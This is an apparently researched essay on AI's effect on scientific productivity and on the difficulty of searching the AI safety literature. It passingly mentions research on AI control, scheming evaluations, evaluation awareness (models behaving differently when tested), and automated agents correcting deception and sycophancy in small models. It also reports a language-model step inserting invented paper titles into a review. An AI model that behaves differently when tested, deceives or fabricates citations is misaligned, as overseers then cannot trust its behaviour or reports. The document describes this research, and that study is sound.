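Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three work for OpenAI, one as a contractor. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages. The Chinese technology site 智东西, in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), gives the split as 28% for reading and learning and 27% for writing and communication. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages without anyone reading them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

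So literature work is among the most common uses of AI in science, though "reading and learning" presumably covers much more than finding papers. The share of messages also doesn't measure the share of time, since one message can start an hour of work while several may be needed to clarify a single sentence.

OpenAI also surveyed about 250 of the scientists, who estimated that AI let them do work of the same quality about 1.9 times as fast. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that they thought coding would take nearly three times as long without AI, and developing ideas twice as long. About 45% said the time spent checking and correcting answers limited AI's value.

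In the survey's most quoted result, 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that respondents were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and to estimate when it would come with AI. About half said three to six years sooner, which implies that research would go 1.4 to 2.5 times as fast. These are forecasts about hypothetical discoveries by people who had signed up for a free AI plan, and they don't show that any discovery has come sooner.

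Enthusiasm extends beyond AI companies' customers. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) reports that 69.2% of researchers in a German survey expected AI to transform or even revolutionise their field within a decade. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, a summary of the same survey, states that it covered 6,215 researchers in June 2024 and that only 44% had used AI tools at least a few times, so many of those who expected such change must have had little or no experience with the tools.

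*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models with a survey of over 600 scientists. Most of its authors are at Google and Google DeepMind, and some are at MIT and other universities. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and spending most of that time on more research. If they now do in 40 hours what would otherwise have taken 47, their speed-up is about 1.2, much less than the 1.9 in OpenAI's survey. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong, but it does show how much the estimated speed-up depends on what a survey asks.

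Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If the seven hours are a total before checking, someone who spends a quarter of them checking saves about five hours overall.

The Google survey also gives some support to the project formula. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. If a laboratory already has more hypotheses than it can test, reading faster will mostly add to the backlog. It could still help if the reading shows which hypotheses to test first or which ones others have already ruled out.

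Anthropic's study, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), covers 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used AI most where it already performed well, rather than on the problems they called hardest. Heavy use of AI for reading therefore doesn't show that reading was limiting their research.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

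The best evidence against relying on people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them comes from software development. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. According to Willison, a programmer who wrote about the trial, the developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20% (1.25 times as fast), but it had added 19% (about 0.84 times as fast).

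METR started a second experiment that August with newer tools, ten of the same developers and 47 new ones.

| Experiment | Developers | Time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the original 16 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

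The later results look better for AI, but both are compatible with no effect. Both also probably understate how much time AI saves. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Such tasks would have shown the largest savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive still. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

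METR (2026) has since analyzed seven staff members' work with a coding agent and estimated that the agent-assisted tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The researcher who did the analysis believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower, because people give the agent tasks that suit it, including some they would never have done by hand.

The newest result is from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the progress the others made in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't keep tasks that suit AI out of the study. But nobody worked without AI, so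 the pilot compares the two models and doesn't show how much AI helps overall.

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring results because it is based on how quickly the company's models improved. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, but the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica notes. The assessment also covers every use of AI at Anthropic, and literature work is probably a small part of that.

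All of these trials and pilots concern coding, so we can learn little from their numbers about reading papers. Developers find many of their mistakes when a program fails to run, but researchers get no such signal when a literature review misses a paper, so they could misjudge a literature tool even more easily than developers misjudge a coding tool.

According to METR, the early-2025 trial was the only study that both asked people how much AI sped them up and measured the effect on the same work. One study is not much reason to doubt every survey, but the largest claims tend to look doubtful when checked. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR looked closely at seven people who had reported, on two or more questions, at least a tenfold increase in the value of their work. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff,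 who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

### More papers, but on fewer topics?

Another way to measure output is to count papers instead of asking researchers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used software to detect abstracts written with the help of a language model. Scientists who started using a language model went on to produce between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background.

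The gains were largest among researchers at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the effect comes from easier writing in English. Language models may not have caused some of the gains, because people may turn to them just when they have a lot to write up. The detector only detects AI-assisted writing, so the result is almost no evidence about AI-assisted reading.

The extra papers are not obviously better research either. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but Kusumegi and colleagues found the reverse in papers written with language models. They describe an influx of manuscripts that are complicated in style but weak in substance. Readers and reviewers lose a quick way to judge quality and have more papers to search through, which could add to the overload that Chu and Evans describe.

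The same study has more encouraging evidence on searching. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 246 million visits to scientific documents, comparing readers who came from Microsoft's Bing, which added an AI chatbot in February 2023, with readers who came from Google. Users of AI search reached a wider variety of work, including more books and more recent and less-cited papers. Scientists who wrote with language models also cited more varied work.

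Many people had feared the opposite, partly because of an earlier change in how researchers search. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) used a database of 34 million articles to study how citations changed as journals went online. As more back issues became available online, researchers cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer of them. Evans suggested that browsing printed volumes had exposed researchers to work they were not looking for, while online search and links took them quickly to whatever everyone else was reading.

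Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) dispute this. In *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, they found that citations had become more widely spread. They looked at overall trends, while Evans compared journals by how much of their archive was online. Both results could hold if something else was spreading citations out faster than online access was concentrating them.

Evans and Kusumegi et al. agree that new search methods lead people to newer work, but disagree about whether that work is more or less famous. The answer probably depends on how a tool ranks its results. A tool that favours highly cited papers, as OpenScholar does, will tend to send everyone to the same papers. Developers can change a ranking much more easily than researchers can change their habits, so neither finding will necessarily apply to the next tool.

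Individual researchers could also read more widely while the field as a whole reads more narrowly. Suppose 100 researchers each cite ten papers on their own topic, with no overlap, for a total of 1,000. An assistant then gives all of them the same excellent list of 30 papers, and they cite those instead. Each researcher now cites three times as many papers, but the total across the field falls from 1,000 to 30.

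*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao et al., 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted research collectively covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other research, and papers that built on the same AI-assisted work were 22% less likely to engage with one another.

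The individual gains are hard to interpret, because ambitious scientists in well-funded groups may be the first to adopt AI. The narrowing is also quite small. More importantly, "using AI" here mostly means using it as a research method, such as training a neural network to classify galaxies or predict the shapes of proteins. Hao and colleagues identified these papers from their titles and abstracts, where researchers wouldn't normally mention using an assistant to find references. They attribute the narrowing to AI drawing researchers towards topics with plenty of data. A search assistant needs only a few papers on a topic, so there is no obvious reason it would cause the same shift.

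AI assistants could also change which questions researchers study, if researchers ask them for ideas. Scientists asked ChatGPT to propose the research question in about 23% of their messages about research ideas, according to 智东西. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant quoted by 许, fears that this will concentrate research on the same popular topics. The scientists in the Google survey reported a tilt towards safer questions, but also more insights from other fields. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) checks whether the language of papers is becoming more uniform, for example through a smaller vocabulary or fewer technical terms. Its title is reassuring, but scientists could start writing alike while studying different things, or keep writing differently while studying the same things.

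### Published answers to "open" problems

Mathematics provides a rare case in which literature search alone changed what mathematicians knew. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which ones are still open. In October 2025, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, mathematicians working with OpenAI, queried the company's GPT-5 model thousands of times about these problems. They found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, and significant partial progress on 11 more. One of the ten, problem 339, had a solution from 2003.

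An OpenAI executive then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers with solutions that Bloom had missed. The executive deleted the post. As Hall describes, AI companies have since turned to generating their own proofs. The October result looks modest by comparison, but it is a cleaner test of searching because the model contributed no new mathematics.

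The speed-up from this is hard to estimate. The ten solutions already existed, so finding them added no new theorems to mathematics. But anyone who had planned to work on one of the ten problems could now choose another, which might save them months, and people could build on results that had gone unnoticed for decades. These benefits would not show up in a study that timed literature searches, because nobody was searching the literature for most of these problems at the time.

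The conditions were unusually good for a literature search. Bloom's site states each problem precisely, so a mathematician can check whether a paper solves it. Rejecting a wrong suggestion took only time, and Sellke and Sawhney had the expertise to do it. When GPT-5 found nothing, the problem stayed on the list, and nobody had to treat the failed search as proof that no solution existed. Few experimental fields have a public list of questions stated so precisely that one old paper could settle them.

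## What makes the AI safety literature hard to search, and what has been built for it?

AI safety has nothing like Bloom's list of open problems, and nobody keeps a complete list of its papers. Many results appear in places that academic search engines don't cover, under names that vary between groups. Since 2020, volunteers and small teams have made several attempts to map the field, some mostly by hand and some mostly with AI.

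### Where safety research appears

Researchers post most formal papers on AI safety to arXiv, a free website for papers that may not have been peer reviewed. Some of these later appear at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Early or speculative ideas often go on LessWrong, a public discussion site, or the Alignment Forum, a smaller, curated one. AI companies also publish on their own blogs and in system cards, the documents they release with a new model to describe how they tested it. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly list of work in the field, OpenAI's system cards run to 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. An index of papers may not include any of that work.

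Conferences are a particularly poor guide to some topics, such as AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. An automated count of papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2019 and mid-2026 found only nine on control, while the *Shallow review* lists 22 pieces of work on it from a single year. The count gave each paper only one topic, so some control papers may be under headings such as monitoring, but the gap is still large.

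Some work isn't public. Arb leaves out privately shared documents and Discord chats. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) mentions instant messages and semi-public notes among the ways researchers exchange ideas. Finding this work requires knowing whom to ask, so a specialist who sits with a research team can find it more easily than a search tool can.

The Shallow review is a good starting point for the researcher with the test prompts. Under "situational awareness and self-awareness evals" (evals are tests of AI systems), it lists 11 pieces of work from one year. One is a paper called *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, which according to its subtitle offers a way of "quantifying evaluation awareness", so somebody may already have run much of the planned experiment. Another, *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, is a LessWrong post that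 a search of academic papers would probably miss. The review lists the paper *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* separately, under "other evals".

### One idea, several names

Only one of those three titles contains the phrase "evaluation awareness". Even the field's name is awkward to search for. When Arb searched arXiv for "alignment", it had to remove unrelated papers about indexing sequences. Some academics write about "steerability" instead, so Arb searched for that too.

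Searches for AI safety papers can miss relevant work in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination, because the two fields use different terms for similar problems. For work on understanding AI systems, safety researchers tend to use the term "interpretability" and ethics researchers "transparency". Safety research on "scalable oversight" also overlaps with ethics research on "accountability". To find papers for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used 114 keywords for AI safety and another 102 for AI ethics. About 83% of the collaborations they analysed stayed within one field, so a safety researcher's colleagues may not know the terms used in AI ethics.

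A keyword search can therefore miss many relevant papers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on giving AI systems human values, started with 128 papers from a search. The reviewers then added others, apparently from reference lists, and ended up with 172. At least 44 of these, about a quarter, did not come from the search.

Following references works less well on the forums. *Literature Review for Academic Outsiders*, a post about LessWrong, says that most authors there probably don't know how to do a literature review. If a post doesn't cite the earlier work it repeats, a tool that follows citations won't connect the two.

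### How big is the field?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The conferences also nearly tripled in size, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290 a year. The automated count of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR put the share at 8.3% for the part of 2026 it covered.

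The number of AI safety papers depends on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro allowed one label per paper and classed 2,182 as safety research. A paper on interpreting a highly capable model would count, but one on explaining a narrower model's decisions would go under "reliability". Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers that matched only their safety keywords, and 609 more that matched both safety and ethics keywords. They covered more venues than Silva and Oduro, including workshops, but did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML. Both studies left out forum posts and any preprint that never appeared at a conference they covered.

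Arb estimates that the field is growing by only about 20% a year, but doesn't say what this figure measures. The number of conference papers can grow much faster than the number of dedicated safety researchers if people from other fields start working on safety, or start calling their existing work safety research.

### The first machine-readable map

Earlier lists of alignment research left out important sources or were hard for a computer to analyse. In 2022, Kirchner and colleagues tried to fix both problems by collecting papers, forum posts and other texts in a single dataset.

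| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Papers and reports published elsewhere | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

Only 12% of the 6,062 items are arXiv papers. A search of arXiv would have missed less than 88% of the field's ideas, though, because many newsletter items summarise papers, and Kirchner and colleagues copied whole blogs, including posts on other subjects. They also collected more than 28,000 LessWrong posts, but used these only for comparison.

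They then analysed the Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers. A language model turned each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first few paragraphs instead. An algorithm called k-means sorted the texts into five groups, putting each text in the group whose average embedding was closest to its own. The researchers named the groups after looking at who wrote most in each one, and checked the names against the most common words:

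- Agent alignment, on AI systems that act in an environment, such as robots
- Alignment foundations, on basic concepts and theory
- Tool alignment, on systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models
- AI governance, on politics, economics and institutions
- Value alignment, on working out what people want and getting AI systems to respect it

Alignment foundations was the largest and oldest group. Work on foundations, governance and values appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, while work on agents and tools appeared mostly on arXiv. Someone who searched only arXiv would therefore have found many of the experiments but missed much of the theory.

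Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of five groups was partly subjective. The groups are also dated, since language models now often work as agents and no longer fit neatly under "tools".

The number of articles grew from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 by 2022. Part of this increase probably came from the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018, which added a new place to publish. Kirchner and colleagues found an apparent sharp drop in arXiv papers after 2019, but suspected that they had missed recent ones because they had built on a bibliography from 2020.

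To find the missing papers, they trained a program to distinguish alignment papers from the other work those papers cite. Given one of each, it scores the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It selected 4,621 papers from arXiv's AI section, more than six times as many as the researchers had collected by hand. With these included, the drop disappeared. But because the program often confuses the two kinds of paper, many of the 4,621 are probably on other topics, so I trust the upward trend more than the count.

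People also disputed what belonged in the collection the program learned from. One reader of the 2020 bibliography, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, objected to judging papers by their authors' motives, because this could favour organisations already known for safety work. The reader argued that if two particular papers didn't belong, about half of the Google DeepMind papers should go too, because they covered almost identical topics.

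### Stampy's dataset and chatbot

Volunteers at Stampy (AISafety.info), a website that answers questions about AI safety, took over the dataset and expanded it. One of them, ccstan99, built early search tools for it while "rapidly drowning in" their "random piles of handwritten notes" from reading about the field (*AI Alignment Literature*, 2022).

The dataset now called the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has 14,271 items, including papers, forum posts, company blogs, course readings and transcripts of YouTube videos. StampyAI provides a script that removes LessWrong posts without certain tags, so the dataset could lose relevant posts that nobody tagged properly.

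Some of the contents have little to do with AI safety. *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*, a later collection that reuses some of the texts, labels an entry on the mathematical meaning of "operator" as "Unrelated". The maintainers warn that the LessWrong posts overemphasise doom and existential risk, which matters to anyone training a language model on them.

StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* has been harder to keep current than to build. In August 2024, the newest file in its public copy on Hugging Face, a data-sharing site, was nine months old. In 2026, a maintainer said on LessWrong that this copy was out of date and named themselves as the main bottleneck. The dataset's software also doesn't collect comments, where forum readers often post their objections.

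Stampy's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions from the dataset, with links to its sources. Users can choose from three levels of difficulty and see a short definition when they hover over a technical term. After each answer, the chatbot suggests follow-up questions that people at AISafety.info have already answered.

Its developers called it a very early prototype and warned that it could give wrong answers despite its citations. Nobody seems to have published a test of its accuracy. It can find forum posts, which is a clear advantage over tools that search only academic papers. But an out-of-date dataset is a serious drawback for anyone checking whether an experiment is new.

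### The yearly Shallow review

Arb Research starts again every year. The 2025 edition of its review covers December 2024 to November 2025, and combines automatic collection with a lot of human work:

1. Software collected more than 3,000 links, including arXiv papers that used certain terms, papers by about 120 safety researchers, Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts on AI, and links from newsletters.
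2. A language model removed links that looked irrelevant and sorted the rest by research agenda, meaning a group of projects with similar aims or methods.
3. The team found that the model had missed things in systematic ways, so they went through a more cautiously filtered list by hand and reclassified the papers.
4. They divided about 70 agendas among themselves and spent around two hours on each.
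5. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the team then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

The 70 agendas took two hours each, or about 140 hours in total, not counting the time spent collecting links. The review has about 800 links, compared with 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research attributes the increase partly to looking harder, so it is not a good measure of the field's growth.

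For many agendas, the review also explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer, who does it, who funds it and what critics have said. This is closer to a literature specialist's work than to a database's contents. The team tried having AI reorganise the agendas to fit the papers, but was unimpressed by the results.

The review leaves out policy, misuse and several other subjects. Its authors describe themselves as "not specialists in almost any of it" and warn that they mostly capture work that is already clear enough to write up as a paper. They add that leaving out a paper is not strong evidence that it doesn't matter.

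Despite the checking, some invented titles got through. A reader who appears to work at AE Studio, an organisation the review covers, pointed out that all three titles listed for its work were wrong, although the links led to real papers. The listed criticism of that work did not exist, and its web address contained the words "example-critique". Arb says people wrote the whole review and used language models only for narrow tasks, such as extracting details from pages and formatting. One of those steps presumably produced the invented titles.

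Four errors in 800 links would be a very low rate, but the reader had checked only one section and didn't know how many others had the same problem. Arb had invited readers to report mistakes, and this is a good argument for publishing such a list where people can comment. The team has since considered updating the review continuously.

### Four thousand papers read by Claude

Corm (2026), in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, relied much more heavily on AI. Corm, a former quantitative trader new to AI safety, wanted an easier way to find papers on a technique or with a useful dataset. Corm completed this project and one other in about a month.

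Corm first asked Anthropic's Claude to find as many safety papers and existing lists of them as it could, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected all the papers that cited at least three of these, about 8,000. Claude read the 3,000 or so that it was confident were about AI safety, and summarized and tagged each one. The database now has close to 4,000 papers.

This method finds papers whatever terms they use, but it favours those that cite commonly cited work, so it would almost certainly miss a psychologist's paper on hiding the purpose of an experiment. It would almost certainly miss many early safety papers too, because a paper from 2020 can cite only whichever of the 350 papers already existed. Corm acknowledges that the database is biased towards the starting papers and newer work, and underrepresents anything not on arXiv.

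Readers on LessWrong quickly found gaps in the database. One asked about forum posts, and Corm replied that the original search had found only a couple. Another asked about Distill, an online journal known for its explanations of neural networks, and Corm found that it had nothing from Distill. A third thought the tags were too broad, since "adversarial robustness" covers several different kinds of attack. Someone else pointed Corm to Stampy's dataset, and Corm started using its code to add forum posts.

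Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and computing needs, but Corm advises readers not to rely much on these scores. Nobody has published an error rate for the summaries or tags. Corm has found the database useful when starting a project, though nobody has measured whether it saves researchers time.

Even with all these papers in one place, readers still have to work out which are worth reading. Corm thinks that most are "not substantive" and that their number makes the good ones harder to find. This is a newcomer's impression rather than a measurement, but Chu and Evans described the same problem in other large fields.

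### Newsletters, reading lists and distillers

People also help each other find good work less formally. Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter summarised new papers and posts for several years, and Kirchner and colleagues included 420 of its summaries in their dataset. Early on, Shah told readers that he would keep adding links to the newsletter's database but could not summarise everything, because a full-time researcher's time was probably better spent on research. People usually give the same reason for hiring a literature specialist.

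Reading lists reflect the interests of whoever keeps them. The writer Gwern Branwen's *'AI safety' tag*, for example, includes papers on deceptive models alongside news stories and a resolution of the Chinese Communist Party. Such a list is better for browsing than for checking whether an experiment is new. Stampy's dataset includes the beginners' reading list from the course AGI Safety Fundamentals.

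Stampy's volunteers are the clearest example of distillers in the field, since they write and revise answers to common questions. A distiller's work helps someone learning what "evaluation awareness" means, but a specialist's question is often too narrow for anyone to have answered it in advance.

No AI safety organisation appears to have a paid post for a librarian or informationist. Safety researchers at universities can presumably use the university library, but that is different from having a librarian who works with their team. The closest equivalents are short projects. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded Arb's review, and Kirchner and colleagues hired contractors to clean up transcripts. An informationist would know more about the subject than Arb's team claims to, and could work on one group's questions throughout the year.

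### Why medicine is easier to search

Medical librarians can search by subject heading, but AI safety has no agreed set of headings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* organises the field largely by stage, from assessing risks to building systems and controlling them after release. Arb first divides it by whether researchers study a model's behaviour or look inside it, and it used a different division the year before. A search that works with one of these schemes may not work with another, or with next year's edition of the same one.

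Medical trials of the same treatment also often measure the same outcomes, such as deaths or blood pressure, which makes their results easier to combine. Two studies of evaluation awareness may measure it in very different ways, one by asking a model whether it is being tested and the other by checking its written reasoning for signs of suspicion. If the first finds awareness in 60% of cases and the second in 20%, the gap may come from differences in the models or in the measurements.

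Readers often can't check a finding by looking for a study that repeated the work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that a pilot study found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it examined. A larger study of at least 30 papers is planned.

Results in AI safety also go out of date faster than results in medicine. A drug that lowered blood pressure ten years ago still does, but a finding about last year's language model may not hold for this year's. Corm complains about papers that present results from models more than a year old as the current state of the field. A systematic review that takes over a year could be out of date by the time it is published.

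AI safety is easier to search than medicine in one way, though, because its literature is smaller. A single medical review can require people to screen tens of thousands of records, while Corm's whole database has about 4,000 papers. At half a minute per abstract, a person could screen all of them in about 33 hours. The screening system that Li and colleagues tested could do it in less than two minutes. A safety researcher with a good collection could therefore skip the search and have an AI check every paper against each new question. Keeping the collection complete, including forum posts and system cards, is harder, and so far has depended on volunteers and one yearly project.

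## Have specialists or AI assistants sped up AI safety research?

No published trial appears to have tested whether literature help, from a person or an AI research assistant, speeds up AI safety research. The closest experiment used AI agents as both librarians and researchers, and it measured the quality of their results rather than their speed. The rest of the direct evidence comes mainly from surveys, most of them about coding.

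### What alignment researchers wanted in 2022

In March 2022, a team planning to build software for alignment researchers asked them how they worked, and 22 replied. Their frustrations included too many papers and posts to read and difficulty finding the relevant ones. One wanted to know when somebody had already had the same idea under a different name, and expected this to save a lot of thinking.

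Two of the researchers estimated that they spent about 10% and 20% of their time reading. Even an assistant that cut this time to zero would make their projects only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast, if they read no more than before. The one who estimated 20% spent half their time programming experiments. A researcher who studied the inner workings of models spent 70% to 75% of their time on that work coding and debugging.

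These figures predate ChatGPT and coding agents. If AI has since cut coding time more than reading time, reading now takes up a larger share. The sample was also tiny, and the team used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to help pick out the main points from the written answers.

The researchers most often said their insights came from talking to other people. A specialist who sits with the team might therefore help them more than one who emails lists of papers.

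### AI librarians working for AI researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe teams of AI agents that try to correct bad behaviour in small language models. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Each project began with a literature review:

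1. Four "librarian" agents searched the web and read papers. They divided up the work into general training methods, methods for that particular failure, its causes and measurement, and recent work on related topics.
2. For each useful method, a librarian wrote an entry in a shared survey. It explained when the method was likely to work and gave a recipe detailed enough to repeat it.
3. Five research agents read the survey and proposed methods of their own. They trained the model for about 30 minutes per method, shared their results, and could add to the survey as they went.

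The librarians were therefore doing a distiller's job as well as searching.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues also ran the system with one part removed at a time. They scored each run by the share of the gap to a perfect result that its best method closed. For example, training that raises a benchmark score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

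| Part removed | Complete system | Without that part |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | 29.4% | 20.7% |
| Forum for sharing results | 23.3% | 17.1% |

The literature review appeared to improve the result by about two fifths, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the 8.7-point drop. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system scored 6.1 points higher in one comparison than in the other. Running both versions ten more times would be cheap compared with a trial on people. At about $4 an hour per agent, it would cost about $19,000 in model use, plus the computing time for training.

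Removing internet access made no detectable difference. The survey may have contained what the agents needed, or they may already have learned much of the literature in training.

Reading the same literature may also have narrowed the agents' ideas. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy used one published technique. Chen and colleagues tried to counter this with an AI judge that searched the web and rejected proposals it did not find surprising enough. The best sycophancy score rose from 23% to 34%, but the new method did worse in simulated conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. For power seeking, the best score stayed at 41%, but the new method did much better in the simulated conversations. The survey may not have caused the narrowing, because five copies of the same model would probably have similar ideas anyway.

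Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The agents' best method outscored the best human one on all seven failures that people worked on, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human score. However, people had only one attempt per idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. People could also use AI to search for papers, so this comparison is of little use for judging the value of literature help.

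### What staff at AI companies report

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 59% of their work (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a poll of research staff taken seven months later. The poll's estimate is much higher than those in METR's survey from around the same time.

| Survey | Who replied | Estimated gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
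| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 times as productive (average) |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | About 4 times the output (median) |
| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times the value (median) |

None of these figures measures literature work separately. The 2025 survey mainly covered coding, and its most specific finding about safety staff is that they used Claude to visualize their data.

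Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March 2026 was somewhat less than fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what that number means. Read literally, it could mean that AI is worth as much to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast. The post says that if this were true, powerful AI should be expected much sooner.

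METR's own staff are more like safety researchers than most people in its survey are. They gave low estimates, possibly because they knew about earlier overestimates. METR also suggests that its staff may have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI helps most.

There is better evidence that AI can do some safety research by itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000. However, one of the agents' best ideas brought no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on a larger model with Anthropic's production system. The agents' advantage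 came from running many experiments, and the study did not separately test the effect of help with the literature.

### Why Ought built Elicit

People in AI safety argued for literature tools before the tools worked well. One such tool, Elicit, began at Ought, a non-profit laboratory. Byun and Stuhlmüller, who worked there, begin their account of building Elicit with the release of GPT-3, which could answer questions and translate without being trained specifically for either task.

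Ought's 2022 progress report, *Elicit*, argues that a shortage of good research holds back progress in many areas, and that language models can read far more than people can. Ought started with literature reviews partly because about 30% of the researchers signing up said they needed the most help with them. Systematic reviews also follow written steps that a developer can copy.

Ought's second argument for Elicit was about how to build AI safely. A developer can train a system on its final results, for instance by rewarding reports that readers like, or supervise each step, such as finding papers, answering the question from each abstract, and combining the answers. Ought thought that supervising the steps was safer, because a system rewarded only for results may learn to make them look good. Supervising the steps also works for questions about the distant future, where nobody can wait for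 the result. By this argument, Elicit could help AI safety even if no safety researcher used it.

Another reason, according to a co-founder of Ought, was that AI was likely to become good at persuasion and at any goal with quick feedback, so somebody should make sure it also helped with harder-to-measure work, such as research on AI policy.

It is hard to say how well these arguments have held up. In 2022, Elicit had about 1,500 users a month. At least 8% of them, or about 120 people, had ties to effective altruism or the rationality community, two movements with a strong interest in AI safety, but many of these people were probably not safety researchers. Ought listed a randomised trial among its ideas for measuring Elicit's impact, but no such trial appears to have come out. Some newer literature agents, including DR Tulu 2, learn from rewards for their final answers, the approach Ought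 hoped to avoid.

### Helping the other side

A tool that helps safety researchers read papers can also help people making AI more powerful. When Ought presented its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to matter for capabilities, it would also be very useful for safety. Ought planned to give more support to safety researchers, though it admitted, "We're not doing this very well today". It also promised to adjust its plans if the downsides outweighed the benefits.

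This reply doesn't settle the question, because a tool can be very useful to both safety and capabilities research and still leave safety research behind. Suppose dangerous AI systems are eight years away and the research needed to make them safe will take ten. If a tool makes both kinds of research 1.25 times as fast, the systems arrive in 6.4 years and the safety research is finished in eight. Safety research is then 1.6 years late instead of two, but governments have 1.6 fewer years to pass laws, and the tool doesn't speed up lawmaking. For safety research to be ready in time, its speed-up factor would have to be at least 1.25 times that of capabilities research.

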